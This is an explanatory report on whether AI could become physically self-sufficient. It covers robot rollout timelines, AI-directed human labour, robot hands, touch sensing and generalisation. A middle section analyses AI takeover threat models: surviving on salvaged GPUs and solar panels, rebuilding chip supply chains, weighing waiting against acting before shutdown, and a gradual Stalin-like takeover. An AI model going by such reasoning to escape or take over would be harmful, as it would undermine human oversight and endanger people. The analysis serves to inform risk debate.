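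Lee therefore expects companies to go on pairing specialised machines with people. A person might unload a driverless truck, for example. The machines might take over 95 to 99 per cent of a job. Companies would then expand by adding more machines and more people, and would have little reason to buy a costly humanoid to do the rest. Output could grow enormously without AI becoming self-sufficient.

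### How far Lee's examples support his dates

Once a prototype has all the abilities of a person, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. This is plausible if production grows fast. If manufacturers made 10,000 such robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made 100 million in about 14 years and a billion in about 17, ignoring those that wore out. But Cotra thinks an AI civilisation might need only millions, and on the same assumptions the first million would take seven years. Much of their disagreement about the roll-out therefore comes from their different estimates of how many robots AI would need.

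Doubling every year would be exceptional for complicated machinery. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks, yet its total number of launches grew by only about 38 per cent a year for eight years. At that rate, a stock of 10,000 robots would take 14 years to reach a million and 29 to reach 100 million.

The roll-out accounts for only 10 to 20 of Lee's 50 years, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 years before anyone builds the prototype. This is a rough reading, since Lee gives no date for the prototype. Starship and Waymo are good evidence that working machines spread slowly, but weaker evidence about how long the first fully capable robot will take. Waymo's difficulty with its rarest cases does have some bearing on that.

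For that part Lee relies more on the human body. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic may likewise never match a human hand, which heals when cut. This is also why he considers "never" possible, though he suspects that enough smart AI would find a way round the problem, perhaps after decades of work on a different kind of technology.

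He also sees knowledge as an obstacle. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but nobody has written down. Cotra again answers with direct training and faster learning.

In August 2026, Brooks made an argument similar to Lee's but more general. He estimated that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over 50. When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, he called that idea the "this time is different" mistake. His examples are a fair warning against enthusiasm, but they all come from technologies that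 people developed, and Cotra's forecast depends on AI doing much of the development. We can't tell from the historical record whether that would change the pace.

### What would change their minds

Brooks has been specific about what he finds missing, though he has not named one result that would change his mind. In his January scorecard he complained that humanoid makers had shown no video of a robot using several fingers to grasp things it couldn't see, or handling several small objects at once in one hand. He added that a person was teleoperating the robot in every live demonstration of manipulation. He also likes a set of 15 challenges from his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old could do. In one, the robot has to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and in another it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. For safety, Brooks wants a new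 kind of walking mechanism.

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would start selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). Sales alone would be a poor test of Brooks's view, because he already expects companies to spend heavily on humanoids that disappoint.

Sales would matter more to Lee, who says he will watch how many humanoids companies make, what they can do, and above all how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He grants that cheap robots with poor hands could do most jobs in redesigned workplaces, so a rapid rise in numbers would count against his view even if the robots weren't especially good. Brooks's argument about touch does little to rule this out, because it concerns robots that must fit into workplaces as they are. But someone would still have to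 redesign each mine or power station separately, and pay for it.

If robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids, Lee will conclude that people are still essential. If employers can put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so.

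## The view that AI does not need capable robots to act in the world

Brooks's and Lee's doubts about robots matter less if AI can get physical work done without capable ones. An AI system could direct people to do the work. It could run on hardware left behind by human industry while crude robots slowly rebuilt the factories, or it could develop living or microscopic machines that copy themselves. Proponents defend these ideas mostly in research notes and online arguments, with much more reasoning than evidence.

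### People as the hands

The most detailed account of AI-directed human labour is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies how advanced AI could transform society. In it, workers carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI system watches them work and gives each of them specific advice. The system can also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory or industry runs. On a complicated project, it can change everyone's instructions when one team falls behind.

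Directing human workers requires only better thinking from AI, so Forethought expects it to come before factories that run without people. It could spread quickly in principle, though workers would have to adapt and regulators might object. It also avoids Brooks's problem with touch, because the worker can feel what the camera does not capture.

Waymo already does something similar on a tiny scale when it pays gig workers to shut car doors. A mostly automated service can evidently hire people for physical tasks it can't do itself. But people at Waymo set up that arrangement, and shutting a door takes no skill, so it's weak evidence that AI could run a mine or a chip factory by giving people instructions.

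Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise total physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

| Gain | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2× | People whose desk jobs AI has taken move to manual work |

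The product is 12, which Forethought gives as about 10. Only the first two gains raise output per worker, and together they raise it sixfold. If 30 million people sustain today's AI systems, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, then 5 million could do the same work at six times the productivity. AI would still need those 5 million, and more if companies used the gain to expand.

Critics of the estimate have focused on the first factor. If workers' output follows a bell curve, the best workers are not far above average, and bringing everyone up to their level would roughly double output. The critics think the real distribution may have a fat tail, with a few workers many times better than the rest, which would make the possible gain much larger. Existing measurements could miss such people because many jobs cap what anyone can produce. On an assembly line, for example, nobody can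 work faster than the line moves. Defenders reply that studies usually find a bell curve, and that very lopsided distributions show up clearly only in elite knowledge work.

The defenders are probably right about physical labour. Even if a few manual workers are ten times as good as their colleagues, an AI system speaking through an earpiece can help the colleagues only if the difference comes from something it can put into words, such as a better order of steps. It can't pass on strength or ten years of practice.

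The other two factors look more doubtful. Manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so the world's office staff couldn't double the manual workforce even if they all switched. Tractors could free many subsistence farmers for factory work, but that would take time and many more tractors. The best firms are presumably productive partly because they have better workers and newer machines, so multiplying the gain from workers by the gain from firms counts some of it twice. With less generous numbers, say 1.5 times for workers, 2 times for firms and a fifth more people, output rises to 3.6 times its current level. Machines and materials also limit output, since a furnace that already runs day and night won't melt more metal just because its operators become more efficient.

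Tacit knowledge is also a problem. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, points out that most people's hands can physically do everything skilled hands do, yet people still find particular skills hard to learn. Chip engineers learn many of their skills through apprenticeship, and an AI system can't guide workers through a technique it hasn't learned. But cameras on experienced workers would be a good way for it to learn such techniques, so its direction should improve the longer people work under it.

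The same recordings could help to train robots, and Forethought expects demand to shift from human labour to robots once people are working about as efficiently as they can. If Cotra is right about robots, AI-directed human labour might last only a few years, but if Lee is right, it could last for decades, and AI would need millions of people throughout.

### Living on what people leave behind

AI that depends on human workers has a strong reason to keep them alive. AI Impacts argues that for an AI system in anything like today's world, killing all humans would be suicide. The argument responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts says the AI would probably lose such a conflict too, because nobody would be left to run the grid. GPUs last about five to seven years,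 and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key companies at each step.

A very capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself. But unless it practised first, its future would depend on untested skills, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than one lying about its goals. It might persuade or enslave the experts it needed, but it would need the cooperation of all of them, and they live all over the world. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize control.

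One reader of the post agreed that AI would need people for more than zero days, but complained that the author hadn't tried to solve the problems from the AI's side. Salvage is an attempt to do that. The AI would run on existing chips and solar panels, use crude robots to collect more of them, and gradually rebuild a chip industry, however many years that took.

Salvage is much easier if each AI system needs little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes guesses that a future kind of AI, closer to the brain than today's language models, could match a person while running on roughly one consumer gaming GPU. He argues that the brain's basic learning method must be fairly simple because it has to fit into a small genome, and that this same method enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

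Two commenters under *Foom and Doom 1* disagreed about whether a superintelligence could keep its hardware running without people. The sceptic said it would depend on human logistics. Without that support, its robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months, and it might be 300 to 3,000 years before AI could keep producing robots. The other commenter asked what would break so soon, and imagined an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two robots that it controlled. Each chip and panel the robots salvaged would add another copy of the AI, and there are GPUs in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres. If one robot broke, the other could fix it. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal.

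The sceptic answered that the electricity grid would collapse within days. The defender replied that the story included a solar panel so that the AI would not need the grid. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could rewire one with car batteries and common parts, so the AI could too. The sceptic had missed the assumption of off-grid power and, once it was clear, agreed that such an AI could slowly and painfully rebuild supply chains from scratch.

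That is a significant concession, but it depends on the AI fitting on very few chips. A gaming GPU and the computer around it might draw 500 watts. If solar panels average a fifth of their maximum output over day and night, running the computer takes 2.5 kilowatts of panels, which fit on the roof of a house. An AI system that needed 10,000 GPUs would take 25 megawatts of panels, or about 5,000 roofs with 5 kilowatts each, and two robots without fingers could not wire up that many.

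Several readers doubted Byrnes's premise. One thought the brain's method might be far more complicated than the genome suggests, because parts of it may take shape only as a person develops. Another objection was that even if one GPU is eventually enough, less efficient versions would probably come first and run on large clusters of chips, so the first AI systems able to threaten humanity would still need data centres and the people who maintain them. In Byrnes's favour, one commenter estimated that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime (roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) cost around $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. That would make experiments with brain-like learning affordable, but nobody has shown that they would produce a human-level mind.

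### How long the chips would last

AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last five to seven years, while the defender of salvage cites reports that they last decades. The difference may come from how the chips are treated. Data centres run their chips hard, but an AI that couldn't replace its chips would keep them cool and free of dust. Nobody has yet run a modern AI chip for 30 years, so the longer figure is at best an extrapolation. IBM's monthly failure rates would imply much faster losses than either side assumes, but those rates include repairable faults.

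Suppose the AI salvages 100 million GPUs and runs them all, and they fail at random at a constant rate. If their average life is *L* years, the fraction still working after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*).

| Average life | Working after 10 years | Working after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 19 million | 670,000 |
| 30 years | 72 million | 37 million |

If each AI system needs one GPU, even the worst case leaves 670,000 human-level systems at work after 30 years. If each needs 10,000 GPUs, the worst case leaves 67 and the best case only 3,700. The number of chips per system therefore matters more than how long the chips last. If most chips instead wore out at about the same age, the AI could run a tenth of them at a time and keep the rest switched off, provided that idle chips don't deteriorate much.

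The AI would have to use those years to build a new chip industry. The defender thinks this could be much simpler than the existing one, which people have optimised for cost. For example, the AI could use machines that draw circuits directly with a beam of electrons. According to the defender, these produce finer detail than the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines in today's most advanced factories and are far easier to build. They are also so slow that the AI might need millions of them, in warehouses covering square kilometres. A human company would never pay for that, but an AI with no other way to get chips might.

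Besides doing lithography, robots would have to purify silicon, make the chemicals and keep everything clean, which would take a great many robots. Going from two robots to a million takes about 19 doublings. If each doubling took a year, the AI would have a million robots in 19 years, while most of the solar panels, which last about 30 years, were still working. If each took three years, it would need 57 years. A robot built from old car parts may also be clumsier than the robot that built it, so quality could fall with each generation. Lee's warning about restarting chip factories without their workers applies even more strongly here, because he assumed that the rest of humanity would be there to help.

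Salvage therefore looks possible for a very compact AI and close to hopeless for one that needs a data centre. Even a compact AI would do better to wait if it put its chance of rebuilding industry now at 60 per cent and its chance of getting through a longer wait and then succeeding at 80 per cent. Those figures could easily be reversed if it expected people to shut it down or a rival AI to appear before the wait was over.

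For this reason, the sceptic expects a successful takeover to be gradual and compares it to Stalin's rise. Stalin waited, made alliances and broke them, and took over a state that other people kept running. Under such an AI, people would go on maintaining the grid until machines could do it. But if the salvage argument is right, AI could meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency while robots still did very little of the world's work.

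### Living and microscopic machines

The main reason to take the third route seriously is that plants and insects copy themselves without factories, spare parts or a global supply chain. If AI could design organisms, or machines of a similar size, that copied themselves from common materials and followed instructions, it might never need robots that can use hand tools. Forethought places nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of things, in the last stage of its industrial explosion, after robot factories. Others think a superintelligence might develop nanotechnology directly because making clumsy humanoids work would be harder.

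To sustain AI, the small machines would have to do more than copy themselves. They would also have to make computing hardware and power it, or make larger machines that could. Bacteria can double their numbers in hours, but they are probably too simple to build anything like an industry. One suggestion is to grow a large mass of small, fast-breeding creatures and turn it into bigger working bodies, roughly as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. Those bodies would then build ordinary mines and factories. The defender of salvage also argued that because brains grow from food and oxygen, a device that thinks and assembles itself must be physically possible.

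These examples establish very little about what anyone could build. A caterpillar follows a programme that evolution produced over millions of years, and it makes only a butterfly. Nobody has grown a computer that runs an advanced AI model, or an organism that builds a factory on request. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how good AI might become but rarely about how hard a particular technology, such as nanotechnology, would be to develop. It recommends starting with a concrete definition of one technology. Discussions of self-copying machines usually lack such a definition.

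Without such a definition, estimates of how long it would take vary widely. Some people imagine that a superintelligence would need only one laboratory and a few days. The sceptic in the salvage argument allowed at least a year for experiments, if the technology is possible at all. Lee thinks AI might need decades of work on new science, while Cotra won't rule out a much shorter time.

The optimists often have in mind the AI systems that taught themselves chess and Go. Those systems could play millions of games, the rules determined who had won, and losing did no harm. Laboratory experiments take time and materials, and their results can be hard to interpret. If each experiment took a week and a design needed 500 of them in sequence, the work would take almost ten years. An AI with a good enough theory to need only 50 could finish in about a year. Running many laboratories at once would help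 only with experiments that didn't depend on earlier results.

Until the first of these machines worked, someone would have to prepare the samples and run and repair the instruments. AI could direct laboratory staff in the same way as factory workers, or use automated laboratories, which still need people to maintain them. AI would need those people until the new machines could copy themselves and maintain the computers it ran on.

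## Whether robot hands are good enough

AI systems would need robot hands to do without human ones, unless someone first invents living or microscopic machines. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra asked whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" keep humanoid robots from being very useful. A robot can have a good hand and use it badly, so the hardware needs to be tested separately from the program that controls it.

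### Why running came first

In April 2026 a humanoid from Honor, a Chinese phone maker, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing, Associated Press (2026) reported. It finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with about 57 minutes for the human world record and 2 hours and 40 minutes for the previous year's fastest robot, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). The winner steered itself, but people remotely controlled about 60 per cent of the entrants. In August another humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, then lost its balance and crashed, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

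Robots have made no such leap in handling objects. Lee says this is because dancing and other large movements are "just physics", whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. A robot's makers know the length and mass of its legs and how strongly each motor turns. They can put those numbers into a simulator and test a control program through millions of falls without damaging a real robot. The road is also fairly predictable, because it is hard and fairly flat and only the feet touch it. But a hand has to deal with objects of unknown weight, stiffness and slipperiness, and its fingers touch, slide and let go at many points.

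A small error in judging an object can ruin a grip. Suppose two fingertips hold a half-kilogram bottle from opposite sides. Friction has to carry the bottle's weight, about 4.9 newtons (N). If each finger presses with force *F* and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, friction can carry at most 2*μF*, so *F* must be at least 4.9/(2*μ*). With *μ* at 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 N. If condensation halves *μ*, each has to press with at least 9.8 N, and a hand that learned only the first grip drops the bottle. The hand can't press hard every time, because it could crush a lighter object such as a paper cup.

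Simulated contact can still be useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, trained a program to move a robot's fingers entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real hand without further training. They randomly varied the shape and physical properties of the hand and the object, pushed the object about, and added noise and delays. They also froze random joints for short periods so that the program couldn't rely on all the simulated motors working at once. Without the freezing, the program did much worse on the real hand. Unlike a running robot, which needs a good model of only one body, this method needs new training for every object, using about 50 minutes of recorded human movements with that object.

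### What the hands are like

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) compares more than 40 robot hands. The figures below for the Wuji Hand and the DexHand021 Pro, both commercial products, are claims by their makers or the press. The third hand's figures come from *MIDAS Hand* (2026), written by the researchers who built it. The human figures for force and weight are rough textbook values for an adult. A dash means Pei lists no figure.

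| | Human hand | Wuji Hand | DexHand021 Pro | MIDAS Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | about 21 in the fingers and thumb | 20 | 22 | 16, of which motors drive 13 |
| Force | several hundred N in a full grip | about 15 N at a fingertip | 50 N | – |
| Touch | about 17,000 receptors | – | sensors across the palm | 283 sensing points |
| Weight | about 400 g | under 600 g | – | 700 g |
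| Lifetime | decades, with healing | over 300,000 cycles | over 300,000 cycles | – |
| Price | – | about $16,000 | – | under $3,000 for parts |

Pei's tables don't list speed, but speed has probably not been the main obstacle. Awiwi, an older research hand from the German Aerospace Center, moved its fingers at about 3,500 degrees a second, fast enough to bend one by 90 degrees in a fortieth of a second.

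Robot hands now have nearly as many joints as human hands. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15 to 38 per cent higher success at stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15, and that going beyond 23 added little. Xiaomi's own hand has 21. Joints have also become cheaper. The Shadow Hand, a long-standing research model, costs more than $100,000, while Unitree's Dex5-S has 22 degrees of freedom and costs about $6,500. *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes a hand with 16 driven degrees of freedom for under $400, though it has no touch sensors yet.

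A hand can have the right joints and still be weak. BiDexHand, a cheap open design, can form all 33 grasps in a standard catalogue, but its fingertips' peak force averages only 2.14 N. By the friction formula, with *μ* at 0.5, two of its fingertips could hold up about 220 grams, and two of the Wuji Hand's about 1.5 kilograms. Linkerbot rates one of its 20-joint hands for a much heavier load, 30 kilograms, although hanging a weight from hooked fingers is easier than pinching it.

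The weights are hard to compare because a human hand's 400 grams exclude the forearm, which holds most of the muscle that closes the fingers, whereas the Wuji Hand's weight includes its motors. The Shadow Hand weighs about 4.3 kilograms with its forearm.

### Motors, rods and tendons

Designers have to decide where to put the motors. In a direct-drive hand like Wuji's, each joint has its own motor and gearbox inside the finger or palm. The control program can move every joint separately, and the effect of each command is fairly predictable. But the motors have to be small to fit, so they are weak and get hot. A hand with many joints needs 16 to 20 motors, each 6 to 8 millimetres across, and they account for most of the hand's cost.

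Many early humanoids have simpler hands, in which six motors push rods that move 11 or 12 joints together. These hands are stiff, strong and cheap, but their fingers can't do much independently, so they are better suited to picking things up than to turning a screw.

Tendon-driven hands are the closest to human anatomy. Their motors sit in the forearm, which keeps the hand light, and pull cords that bend the fingers. Patent analyses suggest that Tesla's latest Optimus hand works this way, with 25 motors and other actuators in each forearm. But the cords rub, stretch and go slack. If a cord that winds round a joint with a radius of 8 millimetres stretches by 1 millimetre, the joint is off by about 7 degrees, and a fingertip 8 centimetres away misses its target by a centimetre.

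Some designers accept that parts will fail and make repairs easier. The hand in *ORCA* (2026) moves each finger joint with a pair of opposing tendons. Its owners can replace every part themselves with one they 3D-print or buy. Its joints pop out of place before they break, and a ratchet tightens slack tendons.

### How a robot fingertip feels

A camera-based fingertip has a soft pad with a tiny camera behind it. When the pad presses against a screw, the camera records the shape of the dent the screw makes. Software can work out from the image where the contact is and whether the object is starting to slide. These sensors give the most detailed picture of contact, but they can be slow. One common model takes 30 images a second, so it can't follow vibrations faster than 15 a second, and an object that begins to slip can vibrate much faster than that.

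Magnetic touch sensors have small magnets or magnetic particles in a soft skin above chips that measure magnetic fields. Pressure moves the magnets, and the change in the field indicates how hard something is pressing and in which direction. PaXini, a Chinese company, puts 1,140 magnetic sensing cells in one hand. The cheapest and most common skins use a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure.

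A robot may need far fewer than 17,000 receptors. In one experiment that Pei cites, researchers cut the touch sensors on a Shadow Hand from 92 to 21, and the hand kept 93 per cent of its performance. That result applies to the tasks they chose, and 21 sensors may not be enough to find a loose thread on a bolt. Touch data from one hand is also hard to reuse on another, because makers use very different sensors.

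### The teleoperation test

If a robot can do a task only when a person operates it, the problem is its control software, not its body. If the person also fails, the cause is less clear, because they may lack practice, a good view or any way to feel what the robot touches.

On easy tasks, robots now pass the test and barely need the human operator. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator used a humanoid to put a bottle in a box and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two policies trained on recordings of the operator's work then did the task without the operator, one succeeding in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 19 of 20.

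Robot hands can do other tasks under human control, but slowly. In *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026), seven people controlled a many-fingered robot hand with a phone strapped to the arm. After two minutes' practice, all seven could do the three tasks tested. Moving three objects across a surface and back took them 74 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for a person using bare hands. Pressing marked piano keys took 76 seconds compared with 21, and taking an object out of an egg carton took 19 compared with 7. The bare-handed person worked at demonstration pace, so the robot hand probably takes more than three times as long as a person working at ordinary speed.

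Li and colleagues tested two ways for an operator to control the Sharpa Wave, a five-fingered robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. In the first, the robot's fingers directly copied the operator's. In the second, the operator showed where the fingertips and the object should go, and a program trained in simulation worked out how to move the fingers. They tried each method 15 times per task.

| Task | Direct copying | With learned finger control |
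|---|---|---|
| Turning a block in the hand | 27% | 80% |
| Using a hammer | 0% | 67% |
| Using a screwdriver | 7% | 73% |
| Replacing a light bulb | 0% | 87% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 6% | 75% |

The second column shows that the hand did not cause most of the failures, so the results in the first column do not mean it was useless. The program used no touch sensors, only the positions of the joints and motion-capture data on the object's exact position and orientation. The hand could therefore screw in a bulb without a sense of touch, but only in a laboratory with tracking cameras and with an object the program had been trained on.

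The results got worse when Li and colleagues replaced the operator with policies trained on 50 demonstrations of each of three shortened tasks, using ordinary cameras without motion capture. The robot drove nails in 73 per cent of attempts, installed a bulb in 47 per cent and swept with a brush in 40 per cent. Most brush failures came at the start, because the robot couldn't place its fingers on the thin handle. The robot drove the nails into foam, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the hand would drive them into wood.

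Other experiments show how much the operator and the controls matter. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), people used a robot hand to fit a gear into place. With one control method, novices succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts and experienced operators in 80 per cent. A second method raised those figures to 44 and 90 per cent. In *NestDex* (2026), the operator controlled the arm while a learned program controlled most of the finger movement. This led to some successes on tasks where ordinary teleoperation had always failed.

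In a user study that Pei describes, operators using one camera-based controller never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. Both tasks require pressing with the right force, which the operators couldn't feel. The robot hand might be why they failed, but the missing feedback is at least as likely a cause.

### Training with and without touch

Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, gave operators some of that feeling back. They used a robot finger that could move only up and down and side to side, with a camera-based sensor at its tip. A pad of 32 tiny inflating domes reproduced the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip. Twelve people had to find and press one of two neighbouring buttons without looking, and ten rolled a peg back and forth. They could all feel the overall force through the handle even with the pad off, but switching it on cut the time they took by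 46 per cent on the buttons and 33 per cent on the peg. On the buttons, inflating all the domes together at each contact also saved a lot of time, although it did not show where the contact was. On the peg, this made no clear difference, and people gained most from feeling the peg's position under the finger.

The robot also learned better from people who could feel more. A policy trained on peg-rolling demonstrations made with the pad took 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, while one trained on demonstrations made without it took 19. That is too few attempts to be sure of the difference, but the first policy was also 29 per cent faster. Both policies received images from the touch sensor, so the improvement came from better demonstrations.

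*Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) and *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) compared policies that receive touch data with policies that rely on cameras. The tasks, such as screwing in a bulb, involve a lot of contact. The table gives average success rates.

| Study | Cameras only | With simple touch input | With the full design |
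|---|---|---|---|
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* | 26% | 42% | 70% |
| *ForeTac-VLA* | 59% | 69% | 95% |
| *Feeling the Unexpected* | 28% | slightly higher | 63% |

The biggest gains are in the last column. *ForeTac-VLA* tested each version 80 times. Simple touch input raised the number of successes from 47 to 55, which could easily be luck, while the full design reached 76. One such design predicts what the robot will feel next, and another passes on only the difference between what the robot expected to feel and what it felt. Without such a design, touch input can make a robot perform worse. In *Feeling the Unexpected*, simple touch input cut the success rate for screwing in a bulb from 28 to 16 per cent. In *AT-VLA* (2026), a robot also did worse with constant touch input than with cameras alone, but it did best when it received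 touch data only during contact.

*VT-WAM* (2026) shows that a camera can miss a loss of contact. When a robot wiping a vase lost contact with it, the view from its wrist camera hardly changed, so the policy continued as if it were still wiping. A version trained to attend more to touch detected the loss and pressed the cloth back against the vase.

These studies probably overstate the value of touch for manual work in general, because the researchers picked tasks in which contact matters and were testing their own designs. More training data can help as much as adding touch. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), extra computer-generated training data raised success by 36.5 percentage points for a policy with touch and 34.5 points for one without, though the policy with touch stayed ahead on every task. A robot may also need touch only during training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich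 Manipulation* (2026) trained a policy with touch data and then ran it on cameras alone. In simulation, the policy inserted a tube in 92 per cent of attempts, but only in 58 per cent when the researchers altered the camera conditions.

Touch does not solve the most delicate work either. *OpenViTac* (2026) compared several families of policies and found that the best policy with touch beat the best without it by 17 percentage points, but all of them still struggled with precise manipulation.

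### Bodies or brains

For light tasks at a slow pace, the evidence favours Cotra's suspicion that robots' brains are worse than their bodies. The same Sharpa hand went from 6 to 75 per cent when only its control changed. Brooks's argument about touch data also holds up fairly well, since touch usually helps and people who can feel the contact teach robots better. But much of what robots lack in touch is software to use the sensors they already have.

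The teleoperation test can't show how long a hand lasts, because each trial takes only minutes. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and lifetime for real industrial use. Market trackers estimate that companies sold about 19,000 robot hands to buyers in China in 2025, but sales don't show how durable the hands are. Pei concludes that durability under realistic loads now limits robot hands more than the number of joints does, and reports that some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object.

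A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. A hand that lasted 300,000 grasps would wear out in 30 days at the upper rate, and one that lasted 500,000, the best rating among leading products, would wear out in about two months at the lower rate. Pei warns against reading such figures as replacement dates, because makers define failure differently and test with different loads. A $6,500 hand that lasted 300,000 grasps would cost roughly 2 cents a grasp, or $220 a day at the upper rate. Pei thinks industry will need hands that last a million cycles, which at the same price would cost roughly $65 a day.

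Cotra's question about a great hand for $100 million is therefore only half answered. Hands costing thousands of dollars are already quite dexterous in light work, but it is still unknown whether $100 million would buy one that can also withstand years of hard use. A self-sufficient AI would need either such a hand or machines that could keep making and fitting new ones.

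## Whether robots can handle tasks and places they were not trained on

How soon robots could take over the AI supply chain depends partly on generalisation, which means applying old skills to new tasks and places. For example, a robot working in a power station will eventually encounter a valve it was not trained on. Li and colleagues' hand-control program would have needed new training for that valve, as for any new object.

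### From picture to movement

Many of the leading robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their makers take an AI model that already handles pictures and text and train it further to output movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots. Suppose someone tells a robot running π0.7 to clean the kitchen. It then repeats this loop:

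1. A higher-level model turns the instruction into the next small step, such as opening the fridge door.
2. An image generator can draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later if the step goes well.
3. The policy receives the step, the drawing, the angles of the robot's joints and pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds.
4. It outputs the next 50 positions for the arms and grippers. Most of the company's robots take 50 positions a second, so this is one second of movement.
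5. Simple, fast controllers drive the motors towards each position in turn.
6. After 15 or 25 positions, a new plan based on fresh pictures replaces the rest of the old one.

The robot therefore revises its plan two or three times a second. About 4 billion of the policy's 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) originally came from Gemma 3, a Google model for pictures and text. A smaller part generates the movements by refining random numbers into a path in five steps.

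Training teaches the policy to imitate the recorded movements by making them more probable. Specifically, it raises the average of log *p*(*a* | *o*, *c*), where *a* is what the recorded robot did next, *o* is the latest data from its cameras and joint sensors, and *c* is the instruction and any other context. Imitation can go wrong when the examples differ. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a cup and half round the right, a policy that averaged their movements would knock the cup over. Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

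### Where the training data comes from

Teleoperated demonstrations record exactly what a policy has to output, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot. Video of people at work is far more plentiful, but it doesn't record the forces involved, as Brooks points out. Simulation needs no robot, but someone has to build each scene.

Robots can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries a task many times, receives a reward when it succeeds, and shifts towards the movements that led to the reward. Someone still has to decide what counts as success and, outside a simulator, put everything back after each attempt.

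π0.7 learned from demonstrations, human video, material from the web and recordings of robots at work, including their failures. Some of the recordings came from specialist policies that had practised making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry with reward. The single general model performed about as well as the specialists, and completed more boxes and varied loads of laundry per hour.

People can also teach π0.7 by talking to it. The company had collected no robot data on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the robot couldn't do it from a single instruction. A person then coached it through each step, such as picking up the sweet potato and opening the air fryer. Ai and colleagues used those spoken instructions to train the higher-level model, after which the robot did such jobs about as well without a coach as with one. Coaching takes much less work than teleoperation,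 but it works only if the policy can already do each small step.

### New kitchens and an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues tested the model π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, people gave it three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. It followed a high share of them, clearly more than the two previous models did. On many familiar tasks, it succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts. The rate was only 60 to 80 per cent when the task was new, or when the task was familiar but the robot had never done it.

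One experiment compared Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model with people at folding a shirt using a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier industrial arms. The company had collected its laundry data mostly on light two-armed robots and had none from the UR5e. Ten operators, with an average of 375 hours' teleoperation experience, tried the task on these arms for the first time and succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts. π0.7 succeeded in 80 per cent. It also gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the bigger arms, while operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper. The experiment tested the operators only on their first attempts, and they might well have improved with an hour's practice.

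The company chose and scored these tasks itself. Its researchers also admit that they can't always tell what is new to the policy, because such a large dataset may contain related skills that nobody collected on purpose. A new kitchen is also much like other kitchens. The results suggest that π0.7 can move between similar places and recombine its skills, but they are weak evidence about whether it could work in a chip factory.

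### Shared tests

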